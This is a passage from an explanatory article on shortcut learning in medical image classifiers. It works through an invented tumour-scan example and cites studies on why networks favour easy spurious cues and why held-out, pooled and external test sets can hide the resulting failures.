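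No single threshold works for the whole hospital, because it has to be between 1.7% and 46% for untreated patients and between 88% and 99.7% for treated patients. If the hospital pooled the two groups of 1,000 patients, the combined classifier's AUC would be 0.83, lower than the 0.875 for the lesion sign alone, because many treated patients without a recurrence would score higher than untreated patients with a tumour.

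Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose correcting the two groups separately. In terms of odds, their formula is:

corrected odds = original odds × (chosen odds of disease ÷ odds of disease in that group's training images)

The odds of a tumour in the training scans were 45 with a treatment sign and 0.102 without one. If the chosen odds are 1, the correction divides the classifier's odds by these numbers, which exactly cancels the effect of the treatment sign. Every patient with a lesion sign then gets a tumour probability of 89%, treated or not, and every patient without one gets 14%. The same correction applied to the treatment-only classifier gives everyone 50%.

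Kina and Petersen tested the idea on chest X-rays, using training images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other patients did not. They then tested the classifier separately on images where the presence of a drain matched the diagnosis and on images where it didn't, which showed either pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.995 when the drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 when it didn't. After they recalibrated each group separately on validation images, the AUC was 0.73 in both tests. The same recalibration would change the combined tumour classifier's AUCs from 1 and 0 to 0.875 in both tests.

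The real network had therefore learned a good deal about pneumothorax, even though a score of 0.23 seems to suggest the opposite. The test set had only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain. The correction also requires someone to know whether each new patient has a drain.

The classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied also seems to have learned more than the treatment sign. Its AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one, and the second figure is well above what a pure drain detector could achieve. In the tumour example, comparing treated and untreated tumour patients separately with all tumour-free patients gives AUCs of 0.998 and 0.86 for the combined classifier, and 0.99 and 0.49 for the treatment-only one.

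### Changing the share of treated patients

The example assumes that 90% of the tumour scans show a treatment sign. The table below shows what happens to the two disputed kinds of patient when that share changes but everything else stays the same, including the equal number of tumour and tumour-free scans.

| Tumour scans with a treatment sign | Score if treated, no visible lesion | Score if untreated, visible lesion | Whom the classifier flags at 50% |
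|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 89% | Patients with a lesion sign |
| 50% | 81% | 81% | Patients with either sign |
| 80% | 87% | 63% | Patients with either sign |
| 90% | 88% | 46% | Patients with a treatment sign |
| 95% | 89% | 30% | Patients with a treatment sign |

False alarms in treated patients without a visible lesion begin when the share rises above 12%. At that point the treatment sign's likelihood ratio is 6, just enough to offset the ratio of one sixth for the missing lesion sign. The classifier misses visible tumours in untreated patients only when the share exceeds about 88.5%. Between these values, it would work as well as the lesion rule in the clinic for first diagnosis, but would still flag everyone in the clinic for treated patients. Testing it only on untreated patients would therefore not reveal the fault.

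The comparison group matters as much as the tumour scans. If the treated share stays at 90% but more than 15% of the tumour-free scans show a treatment sign, instead of 2%, both kinds of error disappear and the best decisions are those of the lesion rule. The share could be that high if the developers included people who had stents for gallstones. Reweighting the existing scans can have a similar effect.

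Experiments on real images support the general pattern. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using X-rays chosen so that, in 95% of them, patients of one sex had fluid and patients of the other did not. With standard training, the AUC was 0.79 on the ordinary test set and 0.46 on one where the link between sex and fluid was reversed.

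They then varied the strength of the link and measured how much corrective methods improved on standard training when the link was reversed. On the X-rays, several methods already helped when the link held in 70–85% of cases. On retinal scans to which the researchers had added an artificial filter effect, gains appeared only at around 90–93%, but reached 40 to 50 percentage points of AUC at 98%. How strong the link must be before a shortcut does harm therefore depends on the images and the cue, and the 88.5% figure is specific to the invented numbers.

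### Unrealistic assumptions

The example treats each sign as simply present or absent, but real signs vary in clarity, so the failure would usually be less complete. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model in which a real and a spurious feature are both measurements with a bell-shaped spread, and the best classifier weights each by its strength. An unusually obvious tumour can then outweigh a missing treatment sign. If the strengths are set so that the treatment sign alone still gives 94% accuracy and the tumour sign alone 87.5%, and untreated tumour patients have the same treatment measurements as tumour-free people, the classifier finds about 29 of the 100 tumours in the untreated clinic, with about 24 false alarms.

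It is also doubtful that the signs are independent within each class. If they are not, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives wrong probabilities, as *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns about dependent medical tests. The direction of the error depends on how the signs are related. Large tumours may be both easier to see and more likely to have led to treatment by the time of the scan. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests agree more often than chance would predict, the second is less sensitive among people who were negative on the first. Here, untreated tumour patients would be less likely to have a visible lesion. If 70% of them had one instead of 85%, the score of an untreated patient with a visible lesion would fall from 46% to 42%.

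Treatment can create the opposite relation by shrinking or removing the tumour while the scan keeps its tumour label. Suppose only 60% of treated tumour scans showed a lesion sign. The classifier would then give a treated patient without a visible lesion a 95% probability of tumour instead of 88%, making false alarms harder to avoid. Untreated patients would benefit only if their tumours were easier to see. The classifier would flag those with a lesion sign only if more than 98% of untreated tumour scans showed one.

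The example simplifies both clinics. In practice, some people awaiting a first diagnosis already have a stent. If 10 of the 100 tumour patients and 18 of the other 900 had one, the classifier would find those 10 tumours and raise 18 false alarms, rather than failing completely. Tumours at first diagnosis may also be smaller than those in the archive. If only 70% were visible, a new threshold would find 70 of the 100 tumours instead of 85, and the AUC among untreated patients would be 0.80. After treatment, scars and radiation damage can resemble a tumour, so the lesion rule would probably be less accurate than the 88.5% in the example.

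The calculation also assumes that training finds the best combination of the two signs. If the treatment sign is easier to learn, a real network might give it even more weight than the odds justify. The network could then end up closer to the treatment-only classifier, which a new threshold cannot fix.

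## Why training settles on the easier cue

A classifier can rely on a treatment sign because the sign is informative in the training data, as in the tumour-scan example, or because it is easier to learn than the lesion sign.

### Loss and gradient descent

The simplest model that can combine the two signs is a logistic model, which has the same form as the last layer of a network. For each scan it computes

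log odds of a tumour = w₁ × treatment feature + w₂ × lesion feature + b

and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b all start at zero, every scan initially scores 0.5.

Developers usually measure the error with cross-entropy loss, which is −log(score) for a tumour scan and −log(1 − score) for a tumour-free scan, using natural logarithms. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the label. A tumour scan that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Scans that the model already scores correctly and confidently therefore add almost nothing to the loss.

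Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. For the logistic model, the update is:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × average of [(label − score) × feature]

The learning rate sets the step size, and the average is over the training scans, or in practice over a small random batch of them. The difference between label and score is the model's error on a scan. A feature gains weight if it tends to be higher on scans the model scores too low than on those it scores too high.

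Suppose each feature in the tumour-scan example is +1 when the sign is present and −1 when it is absent. At the first step, the average in the formula is 0.44 for the treatment feature and 0.375 for the lesion feature, so the two weights grow at similar speeds. But a metal stent is far brighter than the tissue around it, while a tumour may differ from that tissue only slightly. If the treatment feature is instead +3 or −3 to reflect this contrast, its average triples to 1.32, so its weight initially grows three times as fast. Each unit of that weight also moves the log odds three times as far. The treatment sign's contribution to the log odds therefore initially grows about 10.6 times as fast as the lesion sign's.

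As the model puts more weight on the treatment sign, its errors on most scans shrink, and so does the gradient for the lesion sign. Once the model predicts as well as it can from the treatment sign alone, the average gradient for the lesion sign has fallen from 0.375 to 0.083. More than a third of what remains comes from the 100 untreated tumour scans, which make up only 5% of the collection.

This small model recovers if trained long enough. The remaining gradient is not zero, so the lesion weight keeps growing until the model combines the signs optimally. Contrast affects how long this takes but not the final result. If training stops early, the model is closer to the treatment-only classifier.

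Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition under which a very wide network learns a shortcut before the real feature:

shortcut strength × (2 × share of images where the shortcut matches the label − 1) > strength of the real feature

A shortcut that matches the label in 94% of images needs to be only 1.14 times as strong as the real feature, while one that matches in 60% needs to be five times as strong. This result applies only to the early part of training. In an experiment on bird photographs, Fazla and Hashemi fed a network the bird and the background separately at intervals during training, and found that its output for the background settled much sooner than its output for the bird.

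### Informative cues and easy cues

In the tumour-scan example, the model with the lowest possible loss uses the treatment sign, so better optimisation only brings a network closer to that model. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for regression models, where relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on test data from the same source as the training data.

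This can't explain every shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks where something visible in the image fully determines the label. If people label photographs of celebrities by hair colour, a model can in principle reach zero loss from the hair alone, and the person's gender adds no useful information. Networks trained on such photographs still rely on gender.

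Which explanation applies depends partly on where the labels come from. When a radiologist labels a scan by eye, the visible lesion largely determines the label. When the label comes from a biopsy or a cancer registry, some tumours will be invisible on the scan, and a stent then provides information that visible signs of a lesion do not.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how far networks favour simple features. It defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. A feature that is low in one class and high in the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the two classes alternate in several bands needs more.

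In one of their artificial datasets, the simple feature could predict the label with 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could predict it perfectly. Networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. An ideal learner would have used the complex features, so the networks' reliance on the simple feature can't be explained by how well it predicts the label.

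Shah and colleagues also joined small pictures in pairs, a handwritten 0 with a car for one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the other. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly, but randomly swapping the cars and trucks did not change their output. One of these networks had reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so it could learn to tell cars from trucks.

Their mathematical proof is narrower than the experiments, covering a network with a single hidden layer, one simple and one three-band feature, and a short period of training. Puli and colleagues object that a bias early in training does not explain why the network fails to pick up a better feature later. The digit-and-vehicle result also depends on the method. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treated the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis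 as the most important features and found networks that do use the vehicles on the same task.

### Gradient starvation

One answer to the objection is that little error is left to learn from by the time a network could learn the better feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second.

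The paper proves that this happens under three main assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, the task has two classes, and two features of unequal strength are linked in the way the network learns them. The paper illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess.

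The experiments also tested cases outside these assumptions. On Colored MNIST, a standard network classified only 23.7% of test digits correctly, but an ideal learner would also have relied on colour there. The celebrity photographs are better evidence. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and a standard network was 94.6% accurate overall but 40.4% accurate on its worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which makes the gradient fade more slowly, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%.

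### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also reduce the remaining error by memorising the images that contradict the shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of giving a model more than enough parameters to fit every training image. They made errors on rare groups, such as blond men, count more in training. On test images, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it handled worst. This figure rose above 60% in networks large enough to make no training errors, although their average accuracy was better.

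One explanation is that training favours the solution that needs the least memorisation. In the tumour-scan example, a network that relied only on the treatment sign would have to memorise 120 exceptions out of 2,000 scans, compared with 250 if it relied only on the lesion sign. Training would therefore favour the treatment sign, even though its exceptions include every untreated tumour.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. When a shortcut held in more than 99.9% of the training data, the model was wrong on at least two thirds of its worst group. Without the noise features, its error on that group was below one quarter. Model size was not harmful in itself, since larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones when the researchers balanced the groups in simulated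 data.

### Margins

Puli and colleagues showed that even a model that isn't overparameterised can rely more on a shortcut than on a real feature that is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 measurements each. One measurement always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but had the correct sign only 90% of the time. The remaining 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the shortcut had the correct sign only 10% of the time, it was right less than 40% of the time.

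Training settles on the easier cue because of how gradient descent selects among models that make no training errors. An example's margin is the model's output (here, the log odds) multiplied by the example's label, so it is large when the model is confidently correct. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, cross-entropy training moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The perfect feature needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 on the examples where it is correct, and the model can use the noise measurements to fit the exceptions.

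Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut ends up influencing the model more than the perfect feature does if there are few exceptions, there are many noise measurements and the shortcut is large enough. A model with the same margin on every example would use only the perfect feature. The proof is for linear models, but they saw the same behaviour in a neural network trained on similar artificial data.

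This means a stent's high contrast could matter even at the end of training. In the small logistic model, contrast affected only how fast the model learned, because no combination of its two signs could classify every scan correctly. A network that can memorise the exceptions can classify every training scan correctly.

### Data size and choice of optimiser

Two papers from 2026 show that the preference for simple features is not fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels:

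total cost = bits to describe the model + number of images × extra bits per image

The model needs the extra bits because its predictions are worse than the best possible ones. With few images, a simple shortcut takes the fewest bits in total. As the number of images grows, a more complex feature that predicts better eventually saves more bits than its complexity adds. In experiments on coloured digits with small watermarks, networks used different features depending on the amount of data, as the formula predicted.

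However, more data does not always help. With still more images, training may favour a model that also recognises where each image came from and uses associations that hold only for that source. In the tumour-scan example, adding scans from the same archive would not remove the treatment sign from the best solution.

The method of updating the weights also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that learns strong and weak features at the same rate. Every training image showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position also gave the answer. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent learned the digit's shape first and so did better on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. The paper disputes earlier claims that simplicity bias always makes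 shortcuts worse. A metal stent is more like the bright pixel, but results on digits may not carry over to CT scans.

### Chest X-rays with a deliberate skew

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested shortcut learning under controlled conditions. They trained networks to detect heart failure in X-rays from 1,296 Michigan patients with acute respiratory failure, and to detect pneumonia in two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In each skewed training set, one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, all patients with the disease were one sex and all patients without it were the other. Comparison sets of similar size and the test sets had no such link.

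Skewing the training data by sex lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66 for heart failure, from 0.78 to 0.53 for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR, and from 0.82 to 0.63 for pneumonia in CheXpert. Skewing by age, body mass index, race, marital status or insurance also lowered the AUC, although the drop for age among the Michigan patients could have been due to chance. Skewing by pacemaker, the only treatment sign in the experiment, did not lower the AUC, but only 9% of patients had a pacemaker, so the result is too uncertain to rule out an effect.

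These comparisons don't separate the two reasons for relying on a cue, because an attribute that matches the diagnosis perfectly is as informative as a cue can be. Another of the group's experiments comes closer. In three versions of it, the researchers blurred the X-rays of patients with and without heart failure by slightly different amounts. A network trained to recognise the blur did so with an AUC of 0.98 in the easiest version, 0.85 in the middle one and 0.73 in the hardest. Networks that had first trained on the public X-rays then detected heart failure with AUCs of 0.59, 0.64 and 0.83 respectively, compared with 0.82 when trained without a link between blur and diagnosis. The blur matched the diagnosis perfectly in every version, so these differences suggest that the networks relied on it more when it was easier to detect. Networks that had first trained only on everyday photographs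 scored between 0.51 and 0.62, so even the hardest version harmed their performance.

To counter this, the group limited what the network could learn from the skewed data. They first trained it on the public X-rays, then on pneumonia in the Michigan patients, where the diagnosis was not linked to the attribute. Finally, they froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the skewed images to detect heart failure. The table shows the AUC for heart failure on the 111 test patients.

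| Skewed attribute | All layers, starting from everyday photographs | All layers, starting from public X-rays | Last layer only, after pneumonia training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Much of the gain for sex, race and pacemakers came from the public X-rays rather than from freezing the network. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals for age of 0.54 to 0.77 before the remedy and 0.73 to 0.92 after it. The remedy did not remove the shortcut completely, since the heart-failure score still predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92. In the blur experiments, the benefit largely disappeared for the easy and middle versions when the blur was also strongly linked to pneumonia.

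Freezing most of a network does not reliably improve performance. Phuntsho and colleagues found 473 studies of medical foundation models with controlled comparisons, and these showed no consistent ranking of frozen, partly updated and fully updated models. But the comparisons covered general performance, not resistance to shortcuts specifically.

### Outlining organs and lesions

Shortcuts also affect models that outline structures, even though each pixel has its own label and a person can usually draw the outline from the anatomy alone. In the pregnancy ultrasound study described earlier, Lin and colleagues analysed 110 recordings in which an operator froze the picture and then added text and measurement marks. Although the anatomy was unchanged, the model's outlines from before and after the marking overlapped by an average of only 89% for the fetal head and 82% for the cervix. For a model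 trained on images with the marks erased, the averages were 98% and 97%.

The same researchers found a shortcut that involved no added object. Photographs of skin lesions usually have the lesion near the centre. Many networks also add a border of zeros to each image so that they can process pixels at the edge like the rest. Pixels near this border almost always belonged to healthy skin in the training images, so the model learned to label them as background. It then missed parts of lesions that lay near the edge of a picture.

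To correct this, Lin and colleagues cut each training photograph into quarters and kept one at random, so that lesions often touched the edge. A model trained on these quarters outlined lesions about equally well wherever they appeared in the image.

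## Why a held-out test set does not show the problem

A classifier that relies on treatment signs usually does well on held-out images, because they share the biases of the training images.

### What a random split guarantees

Let P be the joint distribution of image, treatment sign and label in the collection, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. When developers hold out a random sample of the scans, that sample also follows P, apart from chance differences. The patients in the clinic follow another distribution, Q. Accuracy on the held-out set estimates accuracy under P. This estimate holds for Q only if the two distributions are alike or the classifier does equally well on every kind of patient.

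Splitting the accuracy by kind of patient makes this clearer:

accuracy = sum, over all kinds of patient, of (share of patients of that kind × accuracy on that kind)

The table does this for the tumour-scan example, using the classifier that combines both signs and has a threshold of 50%.

| Kind of patient | Share of the held-out set | Share of the untreated clinic | Accuracy on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
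| Tumour, treatment sign | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Tumour, no treatment sign | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| No tumour, treatment sign | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| No tumour, no treatment sign | 49% | 90% | 100% |

The last column is the same for the held-out set and the clinic, and only the shares differ. As a result, accuracy falls only from 94% on the held-out set to 90% in the clinic, while sensitivity falls from 90% to zero. A larger held-out set would measure the 94% more precisely, but it would still contain one untreated tumour patient for every nine treated ones.

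### Models that tie on the test set

Several models can score equally well under P but differently under Q. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. The model the developers get then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's initial weights.

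Researchers trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images. Two of the models gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the four familiar camera types, but one model's were less reliable than the other's for the new type. A similar test of ten skin-disease classifiers was less conclusive. Their accuracy seemed to vary by more than chance for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

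In their tests on everyday photographs, fifty identically trained networks had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

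D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from those caused by selection bias. If the data are biased, the model with the best held-out score has to use the spurious correlation, so retraining should produce the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model without the defect could score just as well, so developers cannot use the held-out score to choose it over a defective one.

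In the tumour-scan example, the combined and treatment-only classifiers tie on held-out accuracy, but only the combined one can tell untreated patients apart. Even if the developers chose the combined classifier, it would still use the treatment sign. They could retrain with several random seeds and compare the results on untreated patients. Large differences would be a warning, but close agreement could mean that all the models had learned the same shortcut.

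A held-out score can be of little help in choosing a model. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six networks on one collection of brain MRI images to distinguish three tumour types and "no tumour". On the collection's own test set, their accuracies ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%, and no pairwise difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 1,675 images from another dataset, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. MedSigLIP-448, a foundation model pretrained on medical images and text, had the best result of the six on the validation set but the worst on this other dataset. The networks differed in design and pretraining as well as in their random starting values, so this is underspecification in a looser sense.

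### Too few untreated patients

Suppose the developers set aside 200 of the 2,000 scans in the example. Of these, 100 are from patients with a tumour, 10 of whom are untreated. A classifier that misses all 10 and makes no other mistake is 95% accurate, so failing on every untreated tumour patient, the group the hospital cares about, lowers its accuracy by only five percentage points. With 200 scans, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 91% to 98%, so the loss is no larger than the uncertainty in the overall figure.

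Reporting results for the 10 untreated patients separately would expose a failure this extreme. If the classifier finds none of their tumours, the confidence interval for its sensitivity in untreated patients is 0% to 31%. A less extreme failure is easy to miss. If the classifier finds 8 of the 10, the interval is 44% to 97%, so it could be poor or excellent. A classifier that finds only half of untreated tumours would find at least 8 out of 10 in about one test set in 18.

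Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 untreated tumour patients. With the same mix of treated and untreated patients, the test set would need 600 tumour scans to include that many. By chance, a random split of this collection could also easily put as few as 4 or as many as 16 untreated tumour patients among the 200 test scans.

### Hidden stratification

A developer can calculate separate performance figures only for subgroups that someone has identified. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets within a class that affect how a model trains or performs. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge, and a classifier may perform much worse on some of these than on others. The largest subsets dominate the overall figure. The researchers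 used three methods to look for hidden subsets and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones.

The first is schema completion, in which an expert lists the relevant subclasses in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip-fracture classifier with an overall AUC of 0.994. The classifier found 98% of all 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones and 91% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. The same method showed an effect of treatment on a classifier's performance in a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for abnormal images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Part of that gap arises because only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and misses any subclass the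 expert doesn't think of. A new treatment can also make the list out of date.

In error auditing, a radiologist looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. This is how the group noticed that many missed cases of pneumothorax had no chest drain. Auditing takes less work than labelling everything, but it depends on a person recognising the pattern, and a rare subset may not produce enough errors to show one.

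The third way, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to group the test images by their features and compares error rates between the groups. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of a group with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% of a group with few errors. The method did not work on the limb X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%). A person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

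Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a later version of this idea. They divided the test images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and features from a separate pretrained network. To check the method, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one as unknown. The groups revealed the differences in accuracy that the unknown mark caused, while dividing the images by the known mark did not. On unaltered X-rays, accuracy was near 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the same patients by recorded information, such as sex, age or other illnesses, gave a narrower range of accuracy.

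In that study, the classifier was only 5% accurate on one group of skin images. The group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have labelled nearly all the harmless ones malignant. Because the method also sorts images by prediction, and malignant lesions were rare, it can produce a group made up mostly of false alarms even if the images share no visible feature. Such low accuracy is a reason to inspect the images, but it is not enough on its own to identify a shortcut.

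### How pooling raises the AUC

When a test set combines two groups, some of the pairs of diseased and disease-free patients behind the AUC come from within a group and others from across the two:

pooled AUC = sum, over all kinds of pair, of (share of pairs of that kind × AUC for that kind)

If one group has more disease and the classifier gives everyone in it higher scores, the diseased patient will score higher in most pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient from different groups. The pooled AUC can then be higher than the AUC in either group.

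Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find breast cancer on mammograms from a US hospital and a UK collection. The UK collection supplied 12% of the training exams but 62% of the cancers. The network's AUC was 0.945 on screening exams from both countries together, but only 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the UK exams. They call this the AUC paradox in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US test exams and 31.4% of the UK ones.

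The test set had 102 cancers and 11,491 cancer-free exams from the US, and 590 cancers and 1,290 cancer-free exams from the UK. The shares of pairs below are calculated from these counts. The AUCs for the two kinds of cross-country pair are estimates, based on the pooled result and the difference between these two AUCs that Tsue and colleagues reported. The last column is for a second model, trained on the same number of cancers, and the same number of cancer-free exams, from each country.

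| Exam with cancer | Exam without cancer | Share of pairs | AUC, original model | AUC, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | 13% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 9% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| UK | US | 77% | about 0.98 | about 0.93 |
| US | UK | 1% | about 0.61 | about 0.84 |
| Both | Both | 100% | 0.945 | 0.920 |

More than three quarters of the pairs consist of a UK cancer and a healthy US exam. A network that recognised only the country would reach a pooled AUC of 0.88 on this test set. The country was easy to recognise, since a network trained to do so from the images alone had an AUC of 0.954.

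Balancing the training data raised the cancer model's AUC within each country but lowered its pooled AUC. It also made the country harder to predict from the model's features, with the AUC for that task falling from 0.872 to 0.692. The model's pooled AUC was still slightly higher than its AUC in either country, so balancing only partly fixed the problem.

Mixing types of exam had a similar effect. Diagnostic exams follow up a symptom or a suspicious screening result, so cancer is more common in them (10.2% of diagnostic exams at the US hospital). On the US data, the balanced model's AUC was 0.861 for screening exams, 0.862 for diagnostic exams and 0.903 for the two together. The UK data did not show the paradox for exam type, perhaps because the test set had only 243 diagnostic exams.

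Training a third model on screening exams alone raised the AUC for US screening to 0.882, left the UK figure almost unchanged at 0.919, and lowered the AUC for US diagnostic exams from 0.862 to 0.809. On the pooled screening exams, the original, balanced and screening-only models scored 0.945, 0.920 and 0.905. A developer who chose by pooled score would therefore have picked the original model, which did worst in each country. The US figures are imprecise because they are based on 102 cancers, and the confidence intervals for 0.838 (0.79 to 0.88) and 0.882 (0.84 to 0.91) overlap.

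In simulations by Tsue and colleagues, pooling could also lower the AUC when disease was equally common in both groups but the model scored one group higher. If every score in one group is too high by the same amount, the AUC within that group stays the same, but a threshold that suits the second group will cause many false alarms in the first. The researchers therefore compared the groups' average scores as well as their separate AUCs.

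In the tumour-scan collection, 88% of pairs match a treated tumour patient with an untreated person who has no tumour, so even the treatment-only classifier has an AUC of 0.94 on held-out images. Fewer than 10% of pairs match two untreated patients, which is the comparison the clinic needs.

### When an external test set passes a faulty model

External tests expose some shortcuts, such as those learned by pneumonia classifiers that did worse at new hospitals. They work when the shortcut is less closely linked to the diagnosis at the new hospital, which is often true of the look of a scanner's images or a local text marker. They are less likely to expose a shortcut based on treatment, because doctors elsewhere also put stents into patients with pancreatic cancer, and other archives also contain many scans from after treatment.

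Suppose a second hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and tumour-free scans, with a treatment sign in 80% of the tumour scans and 5% of the tumour-free scans. The classifier from the example would still flag exactly the scans with a treatment sign, so its sensitivity would be 80%, its specificity 95% and its accuracy 87.5%. The developers might well blame the drop from 94% accuracy on a different scanner. If the second hospital had the same mix of scans as the first, accuracy would not drop.

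*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this argument using classifiers for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some of the classifiers' cues came from the way people had assembled the data, and these failed at new hospitals. But the patient's position during the X-ray can be linked to the diagnosis wherever hospitals follow the same practice. If position and disease always occur together in the test data, a model that relies on position makes the same predictions as one that relies on the disease, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The paper's solution is to test on patients for whom the link is known to be broken, such as those on a ward where everyone is X-rayed in the same position. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also cites earlier work that found external data insufficient to establish that a model is reliable.

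Jabbour and colleagues argue that a correlation found at every hospital may be useful. If older people are at greater risk of pneumonia everywhere, for example, a model can reasonably use age. For a tumour classifier, however, the important difference is between patients before and after treatment, and it exists within every hospital. Scans from another hospital's archive may therefore be less informative than scans from the first hospital taken before treatment.

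### Duplicate images and shared patients

Held-out scores can also be too high because the training and test sets contain the same image, or different images of one patient, which share anatomy and scanner settings. Researchers call this data leakage. Selection bias affects the score even when the two sets have no images or patients in common.

Public brain tumour MRI collections have a great deal of leakage, partly because people have built new collections by merging old ones. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8% of the 1,600 test images in a widely used collection had a near-duplicate among the training images. Asare found 35.6% in a later release, using a different criterion. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) reports removing 550 exact duplicates after merging four datasets.

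Leakage can also spoil an external test. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of another popular collection was also in the first, so a model trained on the first and tested on the other would be tested mostly on its own training images. The second dataset in Asare's comparison supposedly came from a hospital in Bangladesh, but 71.8% of its 5,941 images were near-duplicates of images in the main collection. Removing these left the 1,675 images used in the external test.

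It is less clear how much duplicates raise the scores. In Dimock's article *New AI model for brain tumor detection tackles a hidden data problem*, Divya Chaudhary of Northeastern University says that models "were actually memorizing leaked images". Her team reduced the common datasets to 3,522 unique images, and its model still reached 98.5% accuracy. When Vangala and colleagues removed the duplicated test images in a test of nine networks, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points, so the duplicates had not inflated it.

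Asare's networks lost 3.5 to 4.2 points on test images that had no near-duplicate in the training set and shared no identifiable patient with it. But restricting the test set this way also removed nearly all the images from one source, on which every network had been at least 98% accurate. The remaining images were probably harder, which could explain much of the drop.

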